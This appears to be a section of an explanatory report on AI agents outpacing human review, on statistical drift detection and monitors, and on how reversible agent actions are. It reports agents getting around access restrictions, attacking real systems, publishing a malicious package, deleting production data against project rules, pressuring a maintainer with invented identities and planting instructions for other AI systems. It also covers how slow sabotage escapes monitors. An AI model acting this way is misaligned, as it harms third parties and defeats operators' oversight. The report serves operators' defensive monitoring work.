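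By April 2026, the average active developer at the company was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had risen 3.1-fold and the number of human reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

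People reviewed more pull requests, but the number that no person reviewed grew much faster, increasing about ninefold if the percentages and the volumes start from the same baseline. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

This had no obvious effect on quality. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects and incidents. The measures are also unlikely to detect drift, because nobody has a reason to reverse a change that works as its author intended.

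Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that the typical regular contributor to open-source AI projects increased their code output by 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. People still reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use, but wrote fewer than half as many comments per line as before. For pull requests with detected AI use, comments per line fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate, close to what would happen if reviewers wrote the same number of comments on nearly three times as much code. Human review was lowest for accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, where it fell below 30%. In a fixed set of active projects, it fell less, to a median of 40%. The researchers selected these accounts by volume, whether or not they used AI.

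Both studies suggest that human attention grows much more slowly than output. For a simple calculation, suppose a reviewer reads one action a minute and an agent gets faster:

| Agent's actions an hour | Share the reviewer reads | Unread actions an hour | Reviewers needed to read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 600 | 10% | 540 | 10 |
| 6,000 | 1% | 5,940 | 100 |

If 0.12% of the agent's actions are harmful and the reviewer picks actions at random, she reads a harmful one about every 14 hours at any of these speeds. In that time the agent takes, on average, one harmful action at the lowest speed, ten at the middle speed and 100 at the highest. At the same reading speed, Anthropic would need about 22,000 people reading at all times to cover its agents' decisions.

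A reviewer can catch more problems by choosing what to read. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 25% of respondents used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention. Reading the right 1% could catch most of the serious problems, but a reviewer who lets AI choose that 1% depends on its judgement of what looks suspicious.

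### When automated reviewers close the gap

Automated reviewers can easily keep up with an agent. At Anthropic, a monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August, or roughly 21,000 in total. A second system examines records of agents' work afterwards, partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. According to Mint, it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 to people.

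A system like this closes the gap only if it detects the harmful actions and reviewers can handle the cases it sends them. Fifty cases a week is manageable, but it means people see one flagged transcript in 2,000, and machines select which one. The number of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful actions got through.

An automated reviewer may also miss the errors its agent is most likely to make. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring this by comparing how often the reviewer misses the agent's own errors with how often it misses errors someone else planted. Suppose an agent takes 6,000 actions an hour and 2% are faulty. A reviewer that misses 10% of planted errors should let through 12 faulty actions an hour. If it misses half of the agent's own errors because both models learned to treat the same things as normal, it lets through 60.

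Using a different company's model may not solve this, since developers train on much of the same public material. Fixed-rule tools and mathematical proofs about code avoid these shared blind spots, but only for the faults they cover. For the refund agent, a short program that compares dates would catch every 35-day-old receipt, however fast the agent works. Whether to believe a customer who has lost the receipt is harder to reduce to a rule. A second AI model could judge that from the company's policy and the case file, but it may become as lenient as the agent if it also reads the agent's notes. A person who sees the model's verdict before forming a view is not fully independent either.

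### Evidence of slower progress

Several of these studies suggest that agents may not be as fast or independent everywhere as they are at Anthropic. Output at the company that He and colleagues studied hardly changed when the target was announced and took ten months to double. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, with company-wide trends accounting for the rest of the increase. They found no clear gain in older parts of the code, and they describe the company as close to an ideal setting for AI tools. An earlier study they cite found that experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools from early 2025.

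METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when assessors judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests were used. In ordinary use, the median Claude Code turn stayed under a minute while models improved, and Anthropic concluded that people were giving agents less freedom than the models could handle.

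By contrast, Anthropic's internal figures show that Claude did most of the work on 26% of the company's AI research and development tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company assessed that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area measured. A leading AI developer can plausibly be well ahead of its customers, so an operator estimating harm would do better to use action and review rates from its own logs than figures from Anthropic or its customers.

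Human review may not keep pace even when output grows slowly. At He and colleagues' company, AI review covered more pull requests than human review within months of the announcement, well before output per developer had doubled.

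## How long it takes to detect that an agent has drifted

Recognising drift takes four steps. The changed behaviour leaves a trace, such as an entry in a payment log. A monitor, which may be a program or a person, flags the trace. Someone reads the flag and then works out that the agent itself has changed. In the refund example, the trace existed on 1 March and a supervisor noticed an odd refund on 5 March, but nobody understood that the agent had changed until 22 March. Understanding took 17 of the 21 days, so a monitor that flagged the first refund would have saved four days at most.

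### From a trace to an explanation

Some drift barely leaves a trace, as when the trading agents that Arike and colleagues tested failed to sell stocks. An operator can detect such omissions by comparing the log with a list of what the agent should have done, but has to think of doing this beforehand.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour in real time, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or passes the case to a person. Partnership on AI considers this monitoring most needed where stakes are high, actions are irreversible, or the agent has features, such as persistent memory, that make subtle failures more likely. It also warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm operators or miss critical failures.

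When a monitor raises more flags than reviewers can read, each flag waits longer. If a monitor sends 25 flags a day to a reviewer who can read 20, the backlog grows by five a day, and after 30 days a new flag waits more than a week. It is sensible to read the most serious flags first, but early drift tends to produce minor ones, which then wait longest.

Whoever reads the flag still has to rule out explanations other than drift. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues for continuous statistical monitoring of deployed models and lists things that can shift their behaviour, such as new users, different prompts, changes in the documents a system retrieves, and model updates. If wrong refunds double, for example, the cause may be a wave of dishonest customers. The operator can check by giving the agent a set of old requests several times, both with its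 present notes and with the notes it had at approval. If its decisions consistently differ between the two, the notes have changed its behaviour. This might take an afternoon, but it's only possible if the operator kept the old notes.

### The cumulative-sum test

The earlier calculation of when speed cancels out assumed that a test needs a fixed number of actions, *N*, to detect drift. Statisticians have a well-developed theory of how large *N* must be. Its classic tool is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, from E. S. Page's *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). The test keeps a running total of evidence instead of judging each action or day separately, so evidence of a small but lasting change adds up.

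Suppose 0.1% of an agent's actions are bad when it behaves as approved, and the operator wants to catch a rise to 5%. The test has four steps:

1. After each action, work out how much likelier the outcome is at the 5% rate than at the 0.1% rate, and take the natural logarithm. A bad action is 50 times likelier, which gives a score of +3.9. A harmless action is slightly less likely, which gives −0.05.
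2. Add the score to the running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. If the total reaches a chosen threshold, raise an alarm.

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which applies the test to the reasoning steps of language models, writes this as *S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *Z*ᵢ), where *S*ᵢ is the total after action *i* and *Z*ᵢ is that action's score. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a paper on radio signals, shows why the reset is useful. The total tends to fall as long as nothing has changed, so without the reset it could sink far below zero, and evidence of a real change would first have to bring it back up to zero.

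The threshold controls the rate of false alarms. If the operator accepts an average of one false alarm per million actions, a threshold of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, is high enough to guarantee no more than that. Suppose the agent drifts and every twentieth action is bad. The total rises to 3.9 at the 20th action, falls to 3.0 over the next 19 actions, which are harmless, and rises to 6.9 at the 40th. The fifth bad action, which is the 100th action since the drift began, brings the total to 15.7 and triggers the alarm.

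### How many actions the test needs

The average score per action after a change is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the new behaviour and the old. It measures how much evidence each action provides that the behaviour has changed. If the share of bad actions is *p* before the change and *q* afterwards, the divergence is:

> *D* = *q* ln(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*))

The total climbs by about *D* per action and has to reach ln(*A*), where *A* is the average number of actions the operator wants between false alarms. This gives a rule of thumb:

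> detection delay ≈ ln(*A*) / *D*

*Trivium* (2026), a paper on AI controllers that learn from memory, uses a delay of this form, but only for changes that shift the monitored statistic by some minimum amount. The optimality theory goes back to Lorden's *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971), which proposed simple rules that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that their worst-case delay can hardly be improved when false alarms have to be very rare. Pollak sets out the same trade-off in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, where he looks for the shortest expected delay for a required minimum time between false alarms.

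With one false alarm per million actions, the delay differs enormously between a large change and a small one:

| Share of bad actions rises from 0.1% to | Divergence per action | Delay by the rule of thumb | Delay with a tuned threshold | Bad actions before the alarm, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.148 | 93 actions | about 70 | 3 or 4 |
| 0.2% | 0.00039 | about 36,000 actions | about 12,000 | about 25 |

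The two delay columns differ because a threshold of 13.8 is stricter than necessary. For the rise to 0.2%, that threshold would produce only one false alarm in several billion actions. Lowering it to about 5.8 brings false alarms back to one per million actions and cuts the delay by two thirds. The tuned figures come from standard approximations for the average waiting time.

As the last column shows, an agent whose share of bad actions doubles takes 25 bad actions before the alarm, more than an agent whose share rises 50-fold, although about half of those 25 would have happened without the drift.

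The refund agent decides 400 requests a day, so it takes about four hours to complete 70 actions and a month to complete 12,000. If its decisions were slightly worse for a month, it would make about 12 extra wrong refunds, which the retailer can easily afford. For an agent whose bad actions wipe customer records, 12 extra bad actions in a month would be a disaster.

The operator can shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 100,000 actions, a tuned test needs about 6,700 actions to detect the rise to 0.2%. For the refund agent, that rate is one false alarm roughly every eight months, which most retailers could tolerate. Pooling observations from many copies of the agent also shortens the delay if they drift together.

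### When change is gradual

The figures in the table assume a sudden change of known size. *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du, 2013) surveys the theory for this case, in which the statistician knows how the data behave before and after the change. An operator rarely knows how bad a drifting agent will become, and the agent may worsen gradually.

A test designed for a rise to 5% has a positive average score only when the share of bad actions exceeds about 1.3%. If the share climbs evenly from 0.1% to 5% over 10,000 actions, it takes about 2,400 actions to pass 1.3%, and until then the running total keeps falling back to zero. A chance cluster of bad actions could trigger the alarm earlier, but the delay would typically be more than 2,000 actions, compared with 93 for a sudden jump. If the share levels off at 0.2%, this test may not raise an alarm for a very long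 time, whereas a test designed for that rise would need about a month of refund requests to detect it.

Operators can run several tests at once, each designed for a different size of change, but this causes more false alarms and still can't cover every possibility. A test built on wrong assumptions about the change can take longer to detect it than to raise a false alarm, according to *Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when an agent should stop relying on a stored memory.

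### When labels are unreliable

The test requires each action to be labeled as bad or harmless. According to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), the most common way to monitor language-model applications is to measure the quality of their outputs, often with a second language model as the judge.

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged about 5% of healthy cases. Those rates come from one agent's task records, so the following calculation is rough. If a judge made independent errors at the same rates on single actions, it would flag 5.2% of actions before the drift and 7.7% after the share of bad actions jumped to 5%. A tuned test would then need about 1,400 actions to detect the drift, instead of 70.

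A rise to 0.2% would move the share of flagged actions only from 5.25% to 5.30%. The delay would grow from 12,000 actions to about 330,000, which is more than two years of refund requests, so in practice such a judge could not detect drift this small.

The errors may also not be independent. If the judge grows more lenient along with the agent, the share of flagged actions might not change. Labels can also arrive late. If the retailer learns which refunds were wrong only from a monthly audit, detection can take up to a month longer, however good the test is.

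### When the baseline moves

The test compares current behaviour with normal behaviour, so the operator has to know what is normal. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* describes the usual assumptions about the baseline as impractical for the varied inputs and outputs of generative AI. In *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, Mei (2006) reversed the usual task by fixing the detection delay for a given kind of change and then minimising false alarms. This suits an operator who knows more about what bad behaviour looks like than about what normal behaviour will be next month.

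Agents that are supposed to learn are harder to monitor because some change is desirable. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) describes a simulation of five agents that asked each other questions and stored the answers. Some correct answers changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. The researchers tracked a summary of the group's behaviour and raised an alarm whenever it left a band around its past average. When they set the band early in the simulation and left it unchanged, ordinary learning set off repeated alarms. Recalculating the band from the latest 200 rounds solved this.

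Helm and colleagues then made one agent replace more and more of its answers with a stock phrase, until it did so three quarters of the time. The moving band detected this change when it happened over ten rounds. When the change took 800 rounds, the band moved along with the behaviour and mostly failed to detect it, while the other agents slowly became less accurate. They also prove that a slow enough saboteur can escape any moving band of this kind, up to a limit that depends on the system. They conjecture that every monitor has the same trade-off between flagging legitimate learning and missing slow sabotage.

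The saboteur was programmed, and all the evidence comes from simulation. Still, a monitor measures only behaviour, so it would probably also miss unintended drift at the same pace. A partial remedy is to use a fixed standard where the right answer doesn't depend on circumstances, as with the age of a receipt, and to keep the moving baseline for matters of judgement.

A baseline can also be faulty from the start. In the long dialogues studied in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), performance began to decline at the first turn, so the baseline already included the decline. Some versions of the experiment removed this decline and left only the drift the researchers had scheduled. They tuned their detectors on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. One detector, CUSUM, caught the drift within 33 turns in 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama-3 70B and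 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler rule caught 11 and 16, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without drift.

### Detectors for working agents

Dubey tested CUSUM on live agents doing tasks with real tools. The monitor learned from healthy runs what an agent's next step usually looks like, scored each new step by how surprising it was, and added up the scores. This takes a fraction of a millisecond per step and requires no labels. When Dubey deliberately made agents wander off their goal, the monitor caught 66% to 86% of cases in four of the five datasets that included this failure.

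The monitor had to be calibrated on healthy runs from each model. When calibrated on one model, it did no better than chance on another and raised alarms in 75% of healthy runs. Recalibration largely solved this. An operator who switches models therefore has to collect healthy runs again, and the monitor is unreliable in the meantime.

The monitor also needs time to gather evidence. Dubey tested it on an outside collection of agent runs, with the threshold set to allow false alarms in 5% of healthy runs. It caught only about 5% of failures. In 61% of the failed runs, the task ended within three steps of the first mistake. When at least nine steps remained after the mistake, the monitor caught about half of the failures.

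These are failures within a single task, so they don't directly show how well the method would detect drift that lasts for weeks. Longer drift gives a monitor more evidence, but a healthy agent's work may also change in that time. Dubey's monitor and the AI judge failed on different cases. The judge caught every case in which an agent left its goal but only 18% of those in which bad data had corrupted its context, all of which the monitor caught.

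Combining detectors helps only to the extent that they miss different cases. Nagaraj and Lee derive a detection floor that adding monitors can't remove. Similarly, they find that agents built on a shared model remain exposed to the same fault, no matter how many agents there are.

### DriftGuard

Another approach is to check an agent's stored memories for ones that would lead it astray before it acts. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a detector for such memories in *DriftGuard*. To train it, they replayed agents' tasks in pairs, once with the original memories and once with a single memory rewritten to remove anything harmful. They recorded whether the rewrite changed the agent's next action, stopped an attack, prevented a policy violation or made a failed task succeed. They then trained a small language model to predict these effects from information available before the action, so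 the detector doesn't need replays when in use.

In tests with three agent models and three collections of poisoned memories, DriftGuard caught 48% to 73% of the harmful memories while wrongly flagging 10% of the harmless ones. The strongest general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude Opus 5 with examples in its prompt, caught 33% to 56% with the same false-positive rate.

Harmful memories are rare, so false flags can still outnumber correct ones. In the hardest collection, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, about 4% of memories were harmful and DriftGuard caught 55% of them. Among 1,000 memories, it would correctly flag 23 and wrongly flag 96. A person would soon tire of reviewing the flagged memories, but DriftGuard sends them to another model, which rewrites them automatically. In one benchmark, this reduced the success rate of attacks that plant dormant memories from 77% to 3%. DriftGuard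 added an average of 1.5 seconds per task, compared with 6.2 seconds for the next-fastest defence tested.

DriftGuard screens for misleading memories, mostly ones planted by attackers. Despite its name, it does not test whether an agent's values have changed over time. When it recognises a bad memory before the agent uses it, the detection delay is practically zero, but a memory it misses can keep influencing the agent until something else reveals the problem.

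Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their training method, which changes one memory at a time, doesn't capture how memories interact. This could be a serious gap for ordinary drift. In the impatience tests by Dabas and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as badly when a quarter of its notes were biased as when all were. Rewriting one note in such a collection probably wouldn't change the model's behavior, so the training method wouldn't identify any of the notes as harmful.

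### Detection times in real incidents

Statistical tests can flag a large change within hours if someone runs them on the right data. In two incidents from 2026, developers took weeks or months to notice what their agents had done. Detection latency ends when the developer discovers the incident. Disclosure comes later and mainly affects how soon victims can protect themselves.

| | Breaches during Anthropic's evaluations | Australian Medicare portal |
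|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised access | April 2026 | 18 June 2026 |
| Developer discovered it | 24 July | Mid-August |
| Developer notified those affected | 27 July | 10 September |
| Public disclosure | 30 July | 24 September |
| From access to discovery | 12 to 16 weeks | About 8 weeks |
| From discovery to public disclosure | 6 days | About 6 weeks |
| Kind of evidence | Errors by unchanged agents during testing | Error by an agent during a training exercise |

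Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In six runs, the models attacked real systems, affecting three organisations.

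The evidence was in the transcripts from the start. In all four runs by Claude Opus 4.7, the model's written reasoning shows that it recognised the target as real and carried on. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face, and by the next day had found all three incidents among 141,006 runs. Almost all of the delay therefore came before anyone was looking for this behaviour. Anthropic says real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal it sooner.

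One of the breaches also shows that a harm can be stopped without anyone detecting the agent behind it. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after roughly an hour. Anthropic learned only in its July review that its model had published it.

In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent was looking for data on Australian health spending when a government statistics portal denied it access. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the agent got around the restriction and opened non-public files. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation work after the Hugging Face intrusion. The government's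 systems had not detected it, according to Jose and Thomas (2026) in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*.

The government then took days to act on OpenAI's notice. Citing the Guardian, Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI sent the notice to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Staff read it on 11 September. The agency alerted Australia's cyber intelligence service on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email arrived.

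Google has also disclosed incidents in which Gemini agents accessed external systems, but Jose and Thomas give no dates for the access or its discovery, so they don't show how long detection took.

Neither dated case is evidence of drift after deployment, because nothing suggests the agents had changed since approval. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models mostly believed they were in a simulation. But it also says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, and that it will focus more training on this. The behaviour may therefore partly reflect a disposition learned in training.

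These latencies could overestimate or underestimate how long drift would go unnoticed. Anthropic's tests ran without the monitoring it uses for released models, which might have caught the behaviour earlier. But both reviews followed the Hugging Face intrusion, and without it the discoveries might have come much later. The table also excludes any incidents that nobody has found yet. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

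## Which actions of software agents cannot be undone

The lasting harm an agent does in the eight or sixteen weeks before anyone discovers it depends on how much people can still reverse. Reversibility is a matter of degree, because undoing an action takes time and money and often requires help from someone who has no duty to give it. A technician can restore a deleted file from a backup in minutes without asking anybody. Recovering money from a stranger may take months and cost more than the sum at stake, and it fails if the stranger refuses.

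Irreversible doesn't mean serious. Nobody can unsend an email that the recipient has read, but most emails do no harm.

### What undoing each kind of action takes

Deleted data can be restored only from another copy, so recovery depends on where the copies are and whether the agent can reach them too. Without a backup, people have to reconstruct the data from whatever traces remain. In August 2026 Claude deleted a developer's 700 GB home directory, including a week's work, while testing a clean-up script. The developer recovered most of it from version-control records, session logs and similar traces, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

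If an agent discloses a password or access key, the company can replace it within minutes, but it can't take back data that a stranger copied while the old one still worked. Other secrets, such as a patient's medical history, can't be replaced. Anthropic found that the uses of its models include agents that retrieve patients' records.

Whether a payment can be undone depends largely on how it was made. After a mistaken bank transfer, the sender's bank can usually ask for the money back, but the recipient may have spent it or may refuse. A cryptocurrency payment generally doesn't go through a bank, so only the recipient can return the money. Anthropic's data include agents that trade cryptocurrency on their own, although the company couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

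The sender of a wrong message can send a correction, but it helps only people who read it before acting on the original. If an agent has promised a customer a discount, the company has to honour the promise or disappoint the customer.

Published software is harder to withdraw because it runs on other people's computers. A registry can delete a harmful package, but the owner of each affected machine still has to clean it up, and the publisher may not know who those owners are. By the time PyPI removed Claude Mythos 5's package, 15 systems had run it.

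An operator can reverse a change to access rights in seconds, but it takes longer to find out what somebody did with the access in the meantime, and whether they used it to create further accounts or keys that still work. Without a complete log, the operator may never be sure.

### The PocketOS deletion

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane describes how his company, PocketOS, lost its database. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate set-up for testing.

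The agent ran into a mismatch in login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he didn't know it could also delete data. The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. The request deleted the volume, which held the live customer database, in nine seconds and with no confirmation step. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too.

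The written rules for Crane's project prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but nobody disputes that the agent sent the deletion command. Railway published the same command in its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

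Crane noticed quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup.

Reports differ on whether PocketOS recovered all its data. Techzine reports that it could not fully recover the data from the past few months, which matches what Crane wrote while he was still waiting for an answer. On 27 April, however, he posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Full recovery is therefore better supported, although the evidence consists of statements by Railway and its customer, with no outside check.

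The data survived because Railway keeps a separate set of "disaster backups" at another site for events such as hardware failure. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. Crane was wrong that the backups could not be recovered, but he had no way to know that.

Anyone who deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to cancel, but the agent used the API, where deletions took effect immediately. The agent probably had no information about this difference. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Under that rule, Crane, who discovered the deletion within minutes, could have cancelled it.

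Other Railway customers have had less luck. A few weeks later, a user described losing a company's bookings, customer records and financial data in docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The user asked for help 20 minutes after the loss and cited the PocketOS recovery. The user was told that Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a whole volume, but this command had run inside the database and left the volume intact, so Railway could do nothing without backups the customer had set up. In *URGENT*, another thread on Railway's forum, a user on the free plan learned that the company had no internal copies to restore from. These cases may not have involved an agent, but they show that operators can't assume a provider will be able to recover their data as Railway did for PocketOS.

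### Restoring data and reversing consequences

The deletion happened on a Friday afternoon. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental offices to collect cars, but the offices had no record of them because three months of reservations were missing. Crane spent the day helping his clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing his newest clients, although they no longer had accounts in the restored database. Crane expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to sort out.

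Railway recovered the data, but that did not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms. Any customers who had given up and rented elsewhere were still lost, as were the hours spent on emergency work. The recovery probably created more work too, since PocketOS had been running on the old backup for up to three days and somebody had to combine the new entries with the recovered ones.

A technical reversal returns a system to an earlier state, but it does not undo the consequences of what people did while the system was in the wrong state. Those consequences grow with time as more people rely on the error. An operator who enters 100% for recoverability in the harm formula because a tested backup restores every record will therefore underestimate the lasting harm. PocketOS may have recovered all of its data, but some of the harm clearly remained.

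### The deletion of 48,000 files

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared and nobody appears to have verified his account, so the details depend on his word and on press reports such as TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*.

A developer asked an agent to repair software that analyses stock option prices, working on copies and leaving the originals alone. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. In the last, the agent was clearing out an old test copy that contained 614 junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary Windows folder but points to another location, in this case the live files. The clean-up followed the junctions and deleted around 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 should have been deleted.

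The developer used Git, which stores earlier versions of files, but kept its store on the same computer and had no copy elsewhere. The clean-up destroyed the stored contents and left the index, so Git could still list thousands of file names but not restore the files. Claude Code's undo function covers only changes made with the agent's own editing tools, not files deleted by a system command, according to the product documentation cited in Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*.

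The agent told the developer what it had done, so the loss was detected quickly, as at PocketOS. Both cases are single errors rather than drift, but they show what damage an agent can do. Each loss came from a single request or clean-up job, so an operator who counts actions would hardly notice it. In the harm formula, these losses count entirely toward severity.

### How the undo window closes

Deleted data can usually be restored only until the last good backup expires. Railway lets customers schedule backups and keeps daily ones for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days, and monthly ones for 89 days.

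Suppose a customer uses all three schedules and the backups survive the deletion. The last daily backup is up to a day old when the data disappears and expires five to six days later, so if somebody discovers the loss within five days, the customer loses at most one day's work. The last weekly backup expires after 20 to 27 days. After that, only the monthly backup is left, and up to 30 days' work may be missing. The last monthly backup expires after 59 to 89 days, leaving none from before the deletion. Anthropic took 12 to 16 weeks (84 to 112 days) to discover the breaches during its evaluations, so a deletion that went unnoticed for that long would probably be permanent.

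Drift makes this worse, because a drifted agent may quietly change records instead of deleting them. Every new backup then copies the errors, while the older, clean backups expire. In the refund example, the accountant recognised the drift after 21 days. By then, the daily backups of the agent's notes from before the drift would have been gone for two weeks, and the last clean weekly backup might have expired the day before. A monthly backup would still help, but restoring it would also discard everything useful the agent had written since.

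Payments and disclosures have no fixed deadline for being undone, but the chance of undoing them also declines over time. A recipient can spend the money or move it to another account, and each person who copies a secret can pass it on. The table gives invented values for the share of the harm that people could still undo, depending on when they find it.

| What the agent did | After 1 hour | After 1 day | After 1 week | After 1 month |
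|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted records that the provider holds for 48 hours | 100% | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| Sent money to the wrong bank account | 90% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Published an access key | 90% | 50% | 15% | 5% |
| Published a harmful software package | 95% | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Emailed customers a wrong price | 70% | 40% | 20% | 5% |

The recoverable share of the deleted records drops sharply after the second day, because from then on people have to reconstruct the data from emails and other traces. The recoverable shares for the other actions fall more steadily. With these values, a mistaken transfer of €10,000 causes a lasting loss of €1,000 if the company finds it within an hour and €9,000 if it finds it after a month. Finding the deletion after a day instead of a week saves most of the records, but finding it within an hour saves no more.

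### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic sampled nearly a million of its customers' tool calls and found that about 8,000 (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. These are separate totals, so they don't show how many of the irreversible calls had a safeguard.

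Claude classified each call from its context, which may not show whether the action could be undone. Someone who saw only the PocketOS request couldn't have known whether the deletion was final, because that depended on Railway's API rules and on backups at another site. Anthropic also couldn't reliably separate real use from tests, and almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can often undo a change. For an agent that handles refunds or writes to customers, the share of actions that can't be undone could easily be much larger.

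At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour would take 192 irreversible ones a day. Most would be harmless, such as sending an ordinary email. If 0.12% of actions are harmful, as in the earlier examples, and harmful actions are no more likely than others to be irreversible, the agent would take a harmful irreversible action about once every 104 hours. At 10,000 actions an hour, it would take one about every ten hours, and at 100,000, almost one an hour. Over eight weeks, roughly how long OpenAI took to discover its agent's access to the Medicare portal, the agent would take about 13 harmful irreversible actions at the lowest speed and about 1,300 at the highest.

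Harm and irreversibility are probably related in a drifted agent. Nearly all of the refund agent's harmful actions are payments, which only the recipient can reverse. An operator needs to know what share of an agent's *harmful* actions is irreversible, which Anthropic did not measure.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions in one of its 35 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17, which must have occurred in 9 of its 43 runs.

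In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent people messages and files, some of them harmful, and hid instructions where other AI systems might follow them.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but the agents left material behind, and AISI needed help from GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove material and notify users whom the model had contacted. One agent had posted instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports on what the agents left behind. Abandoned accounts and hidden instructions can keep causing trouble after the agent that made them has stopped, so the operator has to find them as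 well as switch off the agent. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the activity had begun on 25 July.

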